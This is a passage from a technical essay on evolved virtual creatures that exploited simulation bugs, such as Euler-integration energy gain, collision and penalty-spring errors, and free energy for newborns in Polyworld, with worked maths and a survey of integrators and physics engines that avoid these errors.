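A creature that just falls always lands in the same place, so an opponent can beat it by moving the cube. Several creatures evolved to bat the cube sideways with one arm and catch it with the other. When Sims matched the best creatures from many runs against each other, one of these won overall because it moved the cube so quickly. Most creatures behaved much the same whatever their opponent did, though a few used light sensors to follow the cube. Sims doesn't describe a match between a falling creature and a batting one, but a falling creature without light sensors would presumably have missed the cube.

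This works only if the opponents are good enough. Matching each creature in a population of 300 against every other would take 44,850 contests per generation. Sims usually reduced this to 299 by matching them all against the highest scorer of the previous generation. In most runs he kept two species that bred separately, and each creature faced the best member of the other species. No creature could win by drawing a weak opponent, but it could succeed with a trick that worked against only one opponent.

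Some of the strategies Sims saw exploited a specific weakness in the opposing species, which often needed only a few generations and a small change to defeat them. Others kept winning until the opposing species evolved something new. In one of the four runs he plotted, one species did well early and the other never seriously challenged it, and a poor trick could survive for a long time in a run like that.

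The scores don't show when this is happening. A creature that ends 0.5 m from the cube scores 1.33 if its opponent is 1 m away, and so does one that ends 5 m away if its opponent is 10 m away. Two incompetent species can therefore produce the same graph as two skilful ones, and Sims had to judge the results by eye. There is also little evidence from other experiments. *In Silicon No One Can Hear You Scream* (2008), which describes virtual creatures evolved to hit each other, notes that researchers had reported few experiments in which such creatures evolved against each other.

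### Polyworld: living on the offspring

The two scores in a cube contest always add up to 2, so one creature can gain only what the other loses. In an ecology, all the creatures can gain at once if the rules allow energy to be created from nothing.

Yaeger, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes an ecology he programmed at Apple Computer in the early 1990s. Its creatures have simple shapes without joints, and their neural networks control seven built-in actions, including moving, eating, mating and fighting. Every action uses energy. Creatures regain energy by eating food that grows in the simulated world or by killing other creatures, whose bodies turn into food. If a population can't sustain itself, the program breeds from the creatures that do best on a conventional score. It stops using the score once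 births keep up with deaths, and selection then depends only on survival.

For a while, Yaeger got only populations of what he called "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. He explains on *Polyworld Movies*, a later page of recordings, that the offspring were an excellent source of food because the program supplied each newborn with plenty of energy and the parents didn't have to give up any of their own.

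The table reconstructs the energy accounts with invented figures, for two parents that kill a newborn immediately and eat all of it.

| Energy units | Program supplies the newborn | Parents supply the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Parents give to the newborn | 0 | 60 |
| Newborn starts with | 60 | 60 |
| Parents recover by eating it | 60 | 60 |
| Parents spend on mating, fighting and eating | 20 | 20 |
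| Parents' combined gain or loss | +40 | −20 |

Yaeger ended the free supply by taking the newborn's energy from its parents. Each parent now gives up a fraction of its energy, set by one of its genes, and the newborn starts with the combined amount. One parent can still gain energy by eating the whole body, because it recovers its partner's contribution as well as its own, but the two parents together always lose energy. A colony can therefore no longer live on its offspring alone, and some of its members have to eat food that grew in the world.

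Yaeger reports in his paper that after this change the behaviour appeared only occasionally near corners, where creatures that moved clumsily tended to collect. On *Polyworld Movies*, he writes that he still sometimes sees clusters and moving swarms but has never again seen the static cannibal populations. He gives no counts in either account.

Food may not have been the main reason these colonies formed, since they still evolved when Yaeger tried a version in which dead creatures left no food. He concluded that the creatures benefited mainly from having mates close by. The free energy could still have helped in that version, if newborns were receiving it. Creatures typically had their first offspring after about 100 time steps. A newborn whose supply lasted longer than that could stay where it was, mate with a neighbour and leave offspring without ever eating, and those offspring would start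 with a full supply too.

The cannibals lived on energy that came from nowhere. This was a physics error, but a shorter time step or a better integrator would not have fixed it, because the program was correctly following the rules Yaeger had written. To check whether the world conserves energy, his program plots the difference between the food energy entering and leaving it, divided by their sum. The line should settle at zero if energy is conserved.

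The revised rules still have a possible gap. The experimenter can set a minimum amount of food for every dead body, and if that minimum is more than a newborn receives, killing newborns creates energy again. Yaeger doesn't report a population that did this.

A rule that exists only to save computing time can also affect which creatures survive. Polyworld caps its population to keep the simulation manageable. One species, the "edge runners", kept running around the border of the world, where they easily met mates. According to *Polyworld Movies*, they bred fast enough to fill the world to its limit, and creatures that behaved differently could then no longer reproduce. The edge runners could shut out their rivals by taking the available places first, without having to outfight them or find more food.

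### Later ecologies

Framsticks, a platform for simulating creatures made of jointed sticks, lets experimenters set the rules of the ecology. In *Framsticks*, Komosinski and Ulatowski explain that a script determines when food appears, how much energy a new creature has and what happens when two creatures touch. In one ready-made experiment, any creature with enough energy produces an offspring, and food appears at random places at a constant rate. In another, student teams enter creatures that have to outlive each other by collecting energy and by winning or avoiding fights. Researchers at Utrecht University simulated predators, prey and food in Framsticks to look for conditions in which the populations stay stable.

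An experimenter who writes such a script could easily repeat Yaeger's mistake. If the script gives each newborn a fixed amount of energy and takes none from its parent, each birth creates energy, no matter how accurately the program simulates the sticks.

The physics also limits what opponents can do to each other. The faster of the two stick simulations in Framsticks saves time by leaving out collisions between parts of the same creature. Miconi and Channon thought that the simplified physics and the shape of the creatures might restrict how they interact. They wanted contests in which prey could evolve to defend itself as well as run away. An opponent that can't block, grip or push properly has fewer ways to counter a simple exploit.

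Turk's *Sticky Feet* describes an ecology that avoids the problem of free offspring by tying every birth to a death. About 100 creatures made of point masses and oscillating springs crawl around a flat world without gravity, so none can win by falling. Each creature that can hunt has a mouth and a heart. When its mouth comes close enough to another creature's heart, the program replaces the victim with a copy of the winner, and about one copy in ten has mutations. A creature gains nothing by capturing its own offspring, because the new copy only replaces the one it captured.

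Turk also checked whether the creatures had improved, which relative scores can't show. In each of 100 runs, he put the most common creature after 500,000 time steps and the most common after 2,000,000 in a shared world, and counted how often each captured the other. The later creature won 87 of these contests, lost 11 and drew two. Many successful creatures had a mouth that swung rapidly from side to side and a heart that trailed behind on a tail, which suits a world where a creature wins by touching its mouth to its opponent's heart.

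This is good evidence that the later creatures were better at capturing others under those rules. It can't show that the rules were sound, because both creatures competed in the same simulator. If a physics error had made the later ones faster, they would still have won. Turk reports no such error, but the springs in his creatures run without using energy, and he leaves a more realistic energy model to future work.

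Competition does little to stop creatures from exploiting a simulation error that is available to all of them. An opponent can beat a creature that relies on a weak trick, such as falling towards a cube that is no longer there, but a creature that gets free energy from an error is harder to beat. If one of Sims's competitors had gained speed by twitching, as his early swimmers did, it would have reached the cube sooner, and the other species' best response might have been to evolve a faster twitch. Because Sims scored creatures by their margin of victory, selection would have kept favouring whichever species got more energy from the error.

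## Computing motion: how twitching creates energy

Sims's twitching swimmers got their spurious energy from the Euler method, the crude integrator his simulator first used. According to Lehman and colleagues, the method worked well for typical motion, but its errors could build up when something moved fast, so a creature could swim unrealistically fast by quickly twitching a small body part.

The account doesn't give the time step or the equations, and the original code isn't available. Two simple models, which don't reconstruct Sims's program, can still illustrate how the Euler method creates energy and why small, fast parts would gain the most energy.

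### A limb that swings back and forth

The explicit Euler method holds a part's velocity *v* and acceleration *a* fixed for a whole time step *h*. If the part's position is *x*, then

new *x* = *x* + *hv*
new *v* = *v* + *ha*.

Suppose a limb swings about a resting position like a weight on a spring, so that the joint pulls harder the farther the limb moves. Its acceleration is −*ω*²*x*, where the angular frequency *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. Its energy is

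*E* = ½*m*(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²),

where the first term is energy of motion and the second is energy stored in the spring. Without friction, *E* should never change. After one Euler step, however, the part in brackets becomes

(*v* − *hω*²*x*)² + *ω*²(*x* + *hv*)² = (*v*² + *ω*²*x*²)(1 + *ω*²*h*²),

because the terms containing *xv* cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)², wherever the limb is in its swing.

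On a graph of *ωx* against *v*, the true motion follows a circle whose radius depends on the energy. An Euler step moves along the tangent to the circle, which always leads outside it, so the errors never cancel.

The table shows the growth for a time step of 1/30 s.

| Swings per second | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy multiplied in one second by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.011 | 1.4 |
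| 1 | 1.044 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.175 | 130 |
| 3 | 1.395 | 21,600 |

A limb that swings three times as fast gains thousands of times as much energy, because the error grows with the square of the frequency and compounds 30 times a second.

In water, the limb also loses energy to drag. If the drag force is *c* times the velocity, the average factor per step becomes 1 − *ch*/*m* + (*ωh*)². If *c*/*m* is 5 per second, a limb that swings once a second loses about 98 per cent of its energy in a second, a little less than it should. At three swings a second, the error outweighs the drag and the energy grows about 475-fold in a second. The two effects balance at just under two swings a second. This agrees well with Lehman and colleagues' account, in which the Euler method failed only for fast motion.

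A creature could easily evolve a springy joint, because Sims allowed a direct connection from a joint's angle sensor to its muscle. If that connection has a negative weight, the muscle pulls the limb back harder the farther it turns. Such a muscle would supply no net energy over a full swing if the physics were exact, but with explicit Euler it supplies more energy at every swing.

Small parts have an advantage because they are easy to turn. Halving a flipper's length, width and thickness cuts its mass to 1/8 and its resistance to turning about the joint to 1/32, so the same muscle swings it 5.7 times as fast. Sims seems to have based his limit on muscle strength on the larger cross-section of the two parts at a joint, so a tiny flipper on a large trunk could have had a very strong muscle.

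The same limit would have stopped the energy from growing forever. Without it, the energy of the frictionless limb, swinging three times a second, would grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³ in a ten-second trial. Once the muscle pulls at full strength, the error adds energy at a roughly steady rate. The flipper then presumably settles into a violent twitch, with drag removing energy as fast as the error adds it.

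To turn this twitch into forward motion, the creature still has to push the water more in one direction than the other, as any swimmer does. In Sims's simulation, water pushed on a surface with a force proportional to the surface's speed, so a flipper with 100 times the energy would move about ten times as fast and push about ten times as hard.

### Drag that speeds a part up

Explicit Euler can also go wrong without a spring. Drag alone should slow a moving part smoothly towards a stop. The acceleration is −*cv*/*m*, so one Euler step gives

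new *v* = *v*(1 − *ch*/*m*).

If *ch*/*m* is 0.1, the part loses a tenth of its speed at each step, which is close to correct. If it is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots and the part reverses direction, but it still slows down. Above 2, the part reverses and moves faster than before, so the drag at the next step is larger. When *ch*/*m* is 2.5, each step multiplies the velocity by −1.5, and after ten steps, or a third of a second, the part is moving 58 times as fast as it was at the start.

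This favours light parts with large surfaces. For a flat plate moving face-on, drag is proportional to the plate's area and mass is proportional to area times thickness, so *c*/*m* depends only on thickness. The next table assumes that *c*/*m* is 10 per second for a plate 10 cm thick, again with a time step of 1/30 s.

| Plate thickness | *ch*/*m* | Euler multiplies velocity by | Correct multiplier |
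|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 cm | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| 1 cm | 3.33 | −2.33 | 0.04 |

In Sims's system, a few mutations to one dimension of a block could have made a harmless flipper thin enough to gain speed from drag.

The same arithmetic applies to some simulated motors. The physics engine MuJoCo can smooth a motor's response with a filter that moves gradually towards each new command. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's manual, warns that the Euler version of this filter diverges if its time constant, which sets how quickly it responds, is shorter than the time step. By the formula above, the filter starts to overshoot at that point, but its errors grow only when the time constant is less than half a step. MuJoCo also offers an exact version, which never overshoots. An experimenter could fix simple drag the same way, by multiplying the velocity by e^(−*ch*/*m*),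 the correct multiplier in the table.

The threshold doesn't depend on speed under the drag rule Sims published, so a thin enough plate would cross it however slowly it moved. Lehman and colleagues blame fast motion, which fits the swinging limb better, but they don't describe the drag rule in the early version. If drag in that version rose with the square of speed, as in Taylor and Massey's water, a part would cross the threshold only when it moved fast enough, which a quick twitch could make it do. Both errors may also have occurred together.

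### Water that never moves

Sims's water was also crude because it never moved, and a better integrator wouldn't change that. A real flipper sets the water around it moving, so a second flipper close behind works in its wake. In Sims's simulation, every flipper in a row pushed against still water. Some of the speed of the swimmers with many matching flippers may therefore come from this simplification.

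*Sexual Swimmers* describes two-dimensional creatures, made of jointed line segments, that evolved to swim in similarly simulated water. The simulation approximates the momentum of their sweeping parts and the drag on them, but doesn't calculate how the fluid flows.

In still water, drag always acts against the motion of a surface, so the drag equation can only take energy out of the creature. The creature gains energy when the program applies that equation in time steps that are too long. Shortening the time step should slow a twitching swimmer, while a swimmer with a row of flippers should keep any advantage it gets from the still water.

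To find out how much a creature's swimming depends on the simulation treating water as still, a researcher has to calculate the water's flow. *Re-examination of Swimming Motion of Virtually Evolved Creature Based on Fluid Dynamics* (Usami, 2007) did this for a creature that had already evolved. Doing it for all 30,000 trials in one of Sims's runs would have taken far more computing.

### Choosing a better integrator

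The most obvious repair is to keep explicit Euler and take **smaller steps**, but this only reduces the energy gain. For the frictionless limb at three swings a second, energy grows 21,600-fold each second at 30 steps a second, about 280-fold at 60 and about tenfold at 150. At 1,000 steps a second, energy still grows by 43 per cent each second, which compounds to 35-fold over a ten-second trial. In the example with drag, going from 30 to 150 steps a second raises the break-even point from just under two swings a second to about 4.4, which a population could still exceed by evolving a faster twitch.

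**Semi-implicit Euler** changes only the order of the calculation. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

new *v* = *v* + *ha*
new *x* = *x* + *h* × (new *v*).

This costs no more than explicit Euler. For the frictionless limb, it exactly conserves

*v*² + *ω*²*x*² − *hω*²*xv*,

which is the true energy, apart from a constant factor, plus a small correction. The true energy rises and falls within each swing but doesn't grow from one swing to the next. The method fails only when *ωh* exceeds 2, or above about 9.5 swings a second with a step of 1/30 s.

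Explicit Euler is now rare in physics engines. DART, an engine used in robotics, takes semi-implicit Euler steps by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. MuJoCo does not implement explicit Euler, and its manual describes the method only for teaching. The documentation of featherstone, a small physics library, recommends explicit Euler for "debugging only".

Semi-implicit Euler doesn't cure the drag problem. It still calculates drag from the old velocity, so the multiplier is still 1 − *ch*/*m*. An **implicit** method calculates the drag from the velocity at the end of the step, which gives

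new *v* = *v* / (1 + *ch*/*m*).

The part now always slows down and never reverses, however thin it is. MuJoCo has an integrator that treats velocity this way. According to the release notes, as copied by Safety CLI, it is most useful for models with fluid drag, such as swimmers, and for motors that control velocity. It can also add little computing time. In timings copied by PyUp for a model with 627 independent directions of movement, one step took 0.5 milliseconds with MuJoCo's Euler method, 0.53 with a faster implicit method and 0.77 with the full implicit method.

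A fully implicit method uses end-of-step values for everything, including the springs. It divides the limb's energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, whereas explicit Euler multiplies it by the same factor. The twitching swimmer would gain nothing, but a good swimmer with a fast stroke would lose energy it should keep. Selection would then favour slow strokes for no physical reason.

These methods also protect less well when the spring is part of an evolved controller, such as a muscle wired to its own angle sensor. An engine that receives only the resulting force can't account for how that force will change during the step. DART can treat a joint's own springs and damping implicitly. According to its documentation, this is much more stable than strong feedback from a controller, and many controller settings that are stable with steps of 1/1,000 s become unstable at 1/60 s.

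**Runge–Kutta** methods calculate the forces several times within each step and combine the results. The common fourth-order version uses four calculations. With a step of 1/30 s, the frictionless limb swinging three times a second loses 2.4 per cent of its energy in a second. Explicit Euler with the same number of force calculations, or 120 steps a second, would multiply the energy by about 19. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta offers less improvement when drag is strong. It fails when *ch*/*m* exceeds about 2.8, while explicit Euler's limit is 2.

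| Integrator, with a step of 1/30 s | Energy of the frictionless limb after one second at three swings a second | Drag speeds a part up if | Force calculations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 21,600 times the original | *ch*/*m* > 2 | 1 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | No lasting gain, but varies by a factor of up to 1.9 within a swing | *ch*/*m* > 2 | 1 |
| Fully implicit Euler | 1/21,600 of the original | Never | 2 to 5 |
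| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 97.6 per cent of the original | *ch*/*m* > about 2.8 | 4 |

**Step control** shortens the step whenever the estimated error is too large. The Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method in Sims's 1994 papers does this with one additional calculation per step. A thin plate or a rapid twitch then takes more computing time to simulate and gives the creature little or no extra speed.

This could even have put twitching creatures at a disadvantage. To keep processors from sitting idle, Sims's program started each new generation before the slowest simulations had finished, and it skipped the creatures still being simulated. A creature that made the integrator take very short steps would have been more likely to miss its chance to breed. Sims doesn't mention such an effect, and it would have affected creatures with complicated bodies too.

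Step control keeps the estimated error in each step below a chosen limit, but the total energy can still change if many small errors go the same way and add up. Sims warns about energy leaks and rounding errors in the same papers where he describes this integrator, so he evidently didn't think it had removed the risk.

### What Sims changed

It seems most likely that Sims replaced the Euler method before he published. If he did, the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method is the natural candidate for the fix, since it would have removed most of the energy gain in both models. But Lehman and colleagues don't identify the fix. They write only that the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving once the exploits had been patched. Sims could have stopped the twitching with shorter steps or a different drag rule and changed the integrator later for other reasons.

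The time step of the early version is also unknown. The papers give one to five steps per thirtieth of a second, but only for the later integrator. If the Euler version took five steps, the energy of the frictionless limb at three swings a second would grow tenfold in a second instead of 21,600-fold. That would still be a large advantage over a swimmer that relied on its muscles.

The story of creatures that hit themselves with their own paddles is harder to trace. Hayles blames a bug in the conservation of momentum but gives no source. She follows the story with Sims's warning about energy leaks, which doesn't mention paddles. Witham (1997) gives an earlier version in a December mailing-list post, *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, recalling a bug that let creatures gain momentum "by clacking two parts together". Witham adds that Sims found the bug this way, but gives no source either.

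The account that Sims co-wrote with Lehman and colleagues makes the core of the paddle story credible, because it includes creatures that launched themselves by knocking two of their own parts together. Those creatures were jumpers, however, and the fault was in the collision code. Only Hayles mentions paddles, and she may be describing the same bug or another one. None of the three accounts connects the blows with the Euler method, so the paddle story is not a second case of the swimmers' exploit.

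## Computing contact: collisions and joints that launch creatures

Sims's jumpers exploited the code that detects and corrects collisions, not the integrator. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature could strike the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way and trigger an error that threw it into the air. They compare these creatures to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

No real animal can jump just by clapping two limbs together. Each limb pushes the other equally hard in the opposite direction, so the pushes cancel out over the whole body. A faulty program could make a creature jump this way through either of two errors. If it pushes one part harder than the other, the creature gains momentum from nothing. If the pushes are equal but much too strong, they drive the parts apart, and when the lower one hits the ground, the ground throws the creature upwards. Lehman and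 colleagues don't say which error occurred. Hayles mentions a bug in the conservation of momentum, which would be the first kind if she means the same bug.

They don't say why it had to be corners either, but corners are difficult for any collision program to handle. When the flat faces of two blocks meet, it is obvious which way to push them apart. When a corner of one block enters another block near one of that second block's corners, three faces are about equally close, and a tiny movement can change which is closest. A program that pushes towards the nearest face might push upwards at one step and sideways at the next. Sims's block creatures had plenty of corners. Taylor and Massey built theirs from cylinders with rounded ends, which have no corners, but they chose that shape because it made collisions quicker to detect.

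### Finding an overlap

Testing every part of a creature against every other part is slow, so Sims's program put each part in a simple bounding box and tested two parts for penetration only if their boxes intersected. Parts that share a joint nearly always overlap where they meet, so when the program tested such a pair, it ignored the half of the smaller part nearer the joint. The smaller part could then swing freely until its far end hit its neighbour.

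The program checks for overlaps only at the end of each time step, and by then a part may have sunk deep into whatever it hit. The greatest possible depth is the speed multiplied by the time step, so a foot that is just touching the ground and moving down at 3 m/s sinks 15 cm in a step of 0.05 s. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of how robot hands learn to handle objects, gives the same estimate for any engine that prevents penetration only by correcting velocities.

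### Impulses

An impulse changes a part's velocity instantly. If a foot arrives at speed *v*, it leaves at speed *ev*, where *e* is a number between 0 (no bounce) and 1 (a perfect bounce). With *e* at 0.5, a foot that arrives at 3 m/s leaves at 1.5 m/s and keeps a quarter of its kinetic energy.

This rule can't create energy in a simple landing, but a mistake in applying it can. At 1.5 m/s, the foot rises only 7.5 cm in one time step, so it still overlaps the ground at the next check. Suppose the program doesn't check whether the foot is already moving out of the ground and gives it a second upward impulse, based on its new speed. The foot then leaves at 3.75 m/s, faster than it arrived. This bug is hypothetical, but a similar small error in collision code could launch a creature that hit itself in just the right way.

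### Penalty springs

A penalty spring pushes two overlapping solids apart with a force proportional to the depth of overlap. It is easy to program and works well for a creature standing still, because the spring settles at the depth where it supports the creature's weight.

Suppose the foot has a mass of 1 kg and the spring a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. If the program computed the motion exactly, the foot would sink 3 cm, by which point the spring would have absorbed all its energy of motion:

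½ × 1 kg × (3 m/s)² = 4.5 J.

The spring would then push it out again, and the whole contact would last 0.031 s. That is shorter than one time step of 0.05 s, so the program can miss the landing entirely and find the foot already 15 cm down. At that depth the spring holds

½ × 10,000 N/m × (0.15 m)² = 112.5 J.

The foot arrived with only 4.5 J of energy. Compressing a real spring that far would take 112.5 J of work, but the simulated foot met no resistance on the way down because the spring's force was zero when the time step began.

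The foot gains even more at the next step. The spring now pushes with 1,500 N, and the program applies that force for the full 0.05 s, although the foot should leave the ground long before the step ends. This adds 75 m/s to the foot's velocity, so it moves upwards at 72 m/s with about 2,600 J of kinetic energy.

The table shows the same landing with shorter time steps. The calculations use semi-implicit Euler and leave out damping and gravity. The foot is just touching the ground when a time step begins.

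| Time step | Depth after one step | Energy in the spring | Speed at which the foot leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 15 cm | 112.5 J | 72 m/s |
| 0.02 s | 6 cm | 18 J | 9 m/s |
| 0.01 s | 3 cm | 4.5 J | 3 m/s |
| 0.001 s | 0.3 cm | 0.045 J | about 3 m/s |

The ratio of the spring's energy to the foot's is *kh*²/*m*, where *k* is the stiffness, *h* the time step and *m* the mass. This is the same quantity, (*ωh*)², that governed the swinging limb. The ratio doesn't depend on speed, so a gentle step has the same problem on a smaller scale. A lighter foot or a stiffer spring makes the problem worse. A softer spring is safer, but the foot sinks further. With a stiffness of 100 N/m, it would sink 30 cm even if the physics were computed exactly.

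The gain also depends on when in the step the foot lands. With a step of 0.05 s, a foot that is 1.2 cm deep when the step ends leaves at the correct speed of 3 m/s, and any greater depth makes it leave faster. A mutation that lengthens a leg by a few centimetres can change the depth at which the program first detects the foot. If the program repeats a trial exactly, the foot lands at the same point in the step every time, so selection can gradually improve the timing.

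Many programs add damping to the spring so that it returns less energy than it absorbs. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) gives a force law of this kind in its account of Drake, a robotics simulator:

force = *k* × (1 + *b* × sinking speed) × depth,

where *b* sets the damping and the force can never become negative, so the ground can't pull a foot back. The force is larger while the foot sinks and smaller while it rises. With a long step, damping can have the opposite of its intended effect. If *b* is 0.2 s/m and the program uses the velocity from the start of the step, the force on the sinking foot rises from 1,500 to 2,400 N, and the foot leaves at 117 m/s instead of 72. Drake uses a special solver to handle the moment of contact properly.

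### How Sims limited penetration

Sims used springs only for slow contacts, so the most violent landings didn't involve them. He also shortened any time step that let a part sink too deep, which limited the energy a spring could store. He didn't publish the depth he allowed, but if it was 1 cm, the spring in the example could never hold more than 0.5 J after a landing. To stay within that depth, the 3 m/s foot would need steps of 1/300 s or shorter around impact, and a limb flailing at 30 m/s would need steps of 1/3,000 s or shorter.

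Sims's joints also contained springs, which pushed a limb back when it turned past its joint's limit. A fast limb that overshot the limit in a single step could therefore have gained energy the same way as the foot. The check on penetration wouldn't catch this, because no solids overlap, but the error estimate in his later integrator probably would.

Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, rebuilt Sims's system on the commercial engine PhysX and mostly omitted explicit joint limits. Instead, a joint stopped turning when the two parts it connected hit each other. The creatures must have struck their own parts very often, but the paper reports none that launched themselves. Self-collision seems safe enough if the collision code is sound, though the researchers weren't testing for exploits.

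### Bodies that overlap at birth

Shortening the time step doesn't help when parts overlap before the first step. Random genotypes and mutations often produce overlapping parts, because nothing in the genotype prevents two limbs from growing into the same space. If two blocks start 15 cm inside each other, a penalty spring of 10,000 N/m stores 112.5 J. The creature could then leap as soon as its trial began, without using a muscle, and its offspring would inherit the overlap.

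Sims dealt with this by running a short simulation before the trial to push overlapping parts apart. If the parts still overlapped, the program discarded the creature. If they separated, the creature stayed in the population, but the energy from the overlap was released during the short simulation instead of the scored trial.

*Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter checks for bodies that evolve to grip, turn and lift objects. Its program turns each joint through its range and carves away any material that would collide. It stops carving before a part breaks up or loses too much volume, and limits the joint to the range that is safe by then. The program then searches for a starting pose in which no parts collide and enough of them are near the object, and discards the design if it finds none. For picking up objects, the training reward also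 includes a small penalty for contact between the robot's own appendages.

Bodies often fail checks like these. When Guo and colleagues tested how well their system turned genotypes into bodies, 18 per cent of the bodies had overlapping appendages or stuck out of the space allowed for the design. Being strict mattered in practice because the team 3D-printed the winning designs, and a printer can't put two parts in the same place.

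### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver works out how much force a contact needs instead of deriving it from the depth. For an ordinary contact that doesn't bounce, it looks for forces that meet three conditions:

1. The solids don't move further into each other.
2. The contact can push but not pull.
3. The contact exerts no force if the solids are separating.

To stop the 1 kg foot in one 0.05 s step, the solver must apply an average force of 60 N, plus about 10 N to support the foot's weight. The penalty spring applied 1,500 N.

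Computing the contact force on one foot is easy, but in a creature with several contacts and joints, each force affects the others, so the solver has to find them all together. Many engines do this in repeated sweeps, adjusting one contact at a time, until the errors are small or the solver reaches a set number of sweeps. If it stops too early, some solids are still moving into each other.

Repeated sweeps work badly when a heavy part touches a very light one. Abuelsamen describes tests by Le Lidec and colleagues in which such solvers failed to converge for a stack of cubes with masses from 0.001 to 1,000 kg. Engineers would rarely build a robot with that range of masses, but evolution could easily produce a creature with it, because a block with a hundredth of another's length, width and thickness has a millionth of its mass. The solvers also produced false jamming forces when several contacts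 shared a load without sliding, as the feet of a standing creature do.

### Baumgarte stabilization

The three conditions concern velocity, so they stop the foot from sinking further but leave it 15 cm underground. Joints can have a similar problem. Sims described each limb only by its joint angles, so his joints couldn't come apart. Taylor and Massey's engine treated every part as a separate body and calculated forces to hold the parts together. They note that this approach can handle closed loops of parts and a larger number of contacts, but small errors can gradually pull the joints apart.

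Their engine, made by the company MathEngine, corrected such errors by Baumgarte stabilization. In its simplest form, this method asks the solver for a velocity that will reduce the error:

correction speed = *β* × error / *h*,

where *β* is the fraction of the error to remove in one step. With *β* at 0.2 and a step of 0.05 s, the buried foot gets an upward speed of 0.6 m/s and rises 3 cm in the first step. With *β* at 1, it gets 3 m/s and reaches the surface in one step.

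The foot still has this speed when it reaches the surface. The solver can push the foot out of the ground but can't pull it back, so with *β* at 1 the foot keeps moving and rises almost 40 cm into the air. The landing should have stopped the foot, but the correction produces a nearly perfect bounce. A creature could hop this way repeatedly with very little work from its muscles.

In one time step, a foot can't sink deeper than its speed times the length of the step. So if *β* is no more than 1, the correction after a single landing can't be faster than the landing. To leave with more energy than it brought, a creature needs another source of error, such as an overlap at birth, an error the solver left behind, or a joint that a strong muscle keeps wrenching out of place. With *β* at 1, a 15 cm overlap at birth produces a speed of 3 m/s from a standstill.

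As an invented example, suppose a creature's movements pull a joint apart by 1 cm at every step, and the simulation runs 20 steps a second. With *β* at 0.2, the gap grows to about 5 cm, after which the correction closes it by 1 cm per step, as fast as the error opens it. The correction then keeps pulling the two parts together at 20 cm/s. In empty space this wouldn't move the creature as a whole, because the parts are pulled towards each other. On the ground, though, a foot that grips while the joint closes and slides while it opens could turn the pull into travel. If the foot did this perfectly, an error too small to notice in one step would carry the creature 2 m over the 200 steps of a ten-second trial.

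### Taylor and Massey's exploding creatures

Taylor and Massey generally used a time step of 0.05 s, between 1.5 and 7.5 times as long as Sims's. Their controllers set the angle a joint should reach, rather than the force at the joint as in Sims's system, and the program applied whatever turning force would move the joint towards that angle. Useful movements evolved much faster as a result, but this kind of muscle acts like a spring and carries the same risk when it is stiff and the limb is light.

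The researchers tried several ways of limiting the forces, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the physics engine to calculate at the time step used. Numerical errors built up until the solver failed. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the creature seemed to blow apart, its pieces flying off in random directions.

An explosion like this could earn an excellent score, because Taylor and Massey mostly measured how far the centre of mass moved. If one of five equal parts flies off at 100 m/s and the others stay put, the centre of mass moves at 20 m/s, far faster than any of their swimmers could have gone. Taylor and Massey removed such creatures during the trial, so they don't say whether any ever won.

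The physics engine issued warnings when it was close to failing, so the program counted the warnings for each creature and ended the trial if there were too many. It also stopped a trial immediately if it found signs that the creature had already exploded, such as very high velocities.

The first check catches some creatures before they explode, but it allows a few warnings. A creature could gain a little energy from the same errors while staying below the limit, and selection would favour it. A stricter limit would allow less of this but also remove more creatures that move fast legitimately. Taylor and Massey don't give their limits or the number of trials they stopped.

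They found a later version of MathEngine much more stable, but they saw weaknesses in every engine they had used for this work, including its competitor Havok. They concluded that an evolutionary system would probably need some checks of this kind with any engine. Newer versions also offered a better muscle. The program set a target joint speed and a maximum force, and the solver produced that speed only if the force needed was within the limit. Because the solver calculated the muscle's force along with the contacts and joints, the muscle couldn't require more force than the engine could deliver.

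### NERO's wall-climbing robots

In the video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), the robots' controllers evolve while people play. Players put walls around their robots to teach them to find a way around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that, during development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. A little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, made this possible. After the developers fixed it, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

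The account doesn't explain the bug. The engine may have corrected a robot's overlap with the wall by pushing the robot slightly upwards as well as outwards. A robot that wiggled would then press into the wall repeatedly and rise a little each time. Voxel robots later gained speed from repeated corrections of this kind when they sank into the ground.

NERO's robots did not need unusual bodies to find the fault. Other people had already made games with Torque, a commercial engine, but the bug had evidently not become well known through ordinary play. Human players have little reason to wiggle against a wall for long, while evolution keeps any movement that gets a robot to the other side.

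### Contact in current engines

Few researchers now write their own collision code. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys over a hundred studies on designing bodies and controllers together. Researchers in these studies often simulate rigid bodies with MuJoCo, Bullet or Isaac Gym, which runs PhysX on graphics processors. Many simulate soft bodies with Evogym or simulators built with the programming language Taichi. *RoboMoRe*, for example, uses MuJoCo, and Guo and colleagues use Isaac Lab, a successor to Isaac Gym.

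For rigid bodies, these engines mostly use one of two approaches. Bullet and PhysX treat contact as hard (solids shouldn't overlap) and find the forces by repeated sweeps. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft. It accepts some overlap so that it can turn the problem into a convex optimization, which always has a definite best answer. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) groups Drake with MuJoCo, and the older engines ODE and DART with PhysX. The table also includes Dojo, a research engine that solves for the positions at the end of the step.

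| Approach | Engines | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
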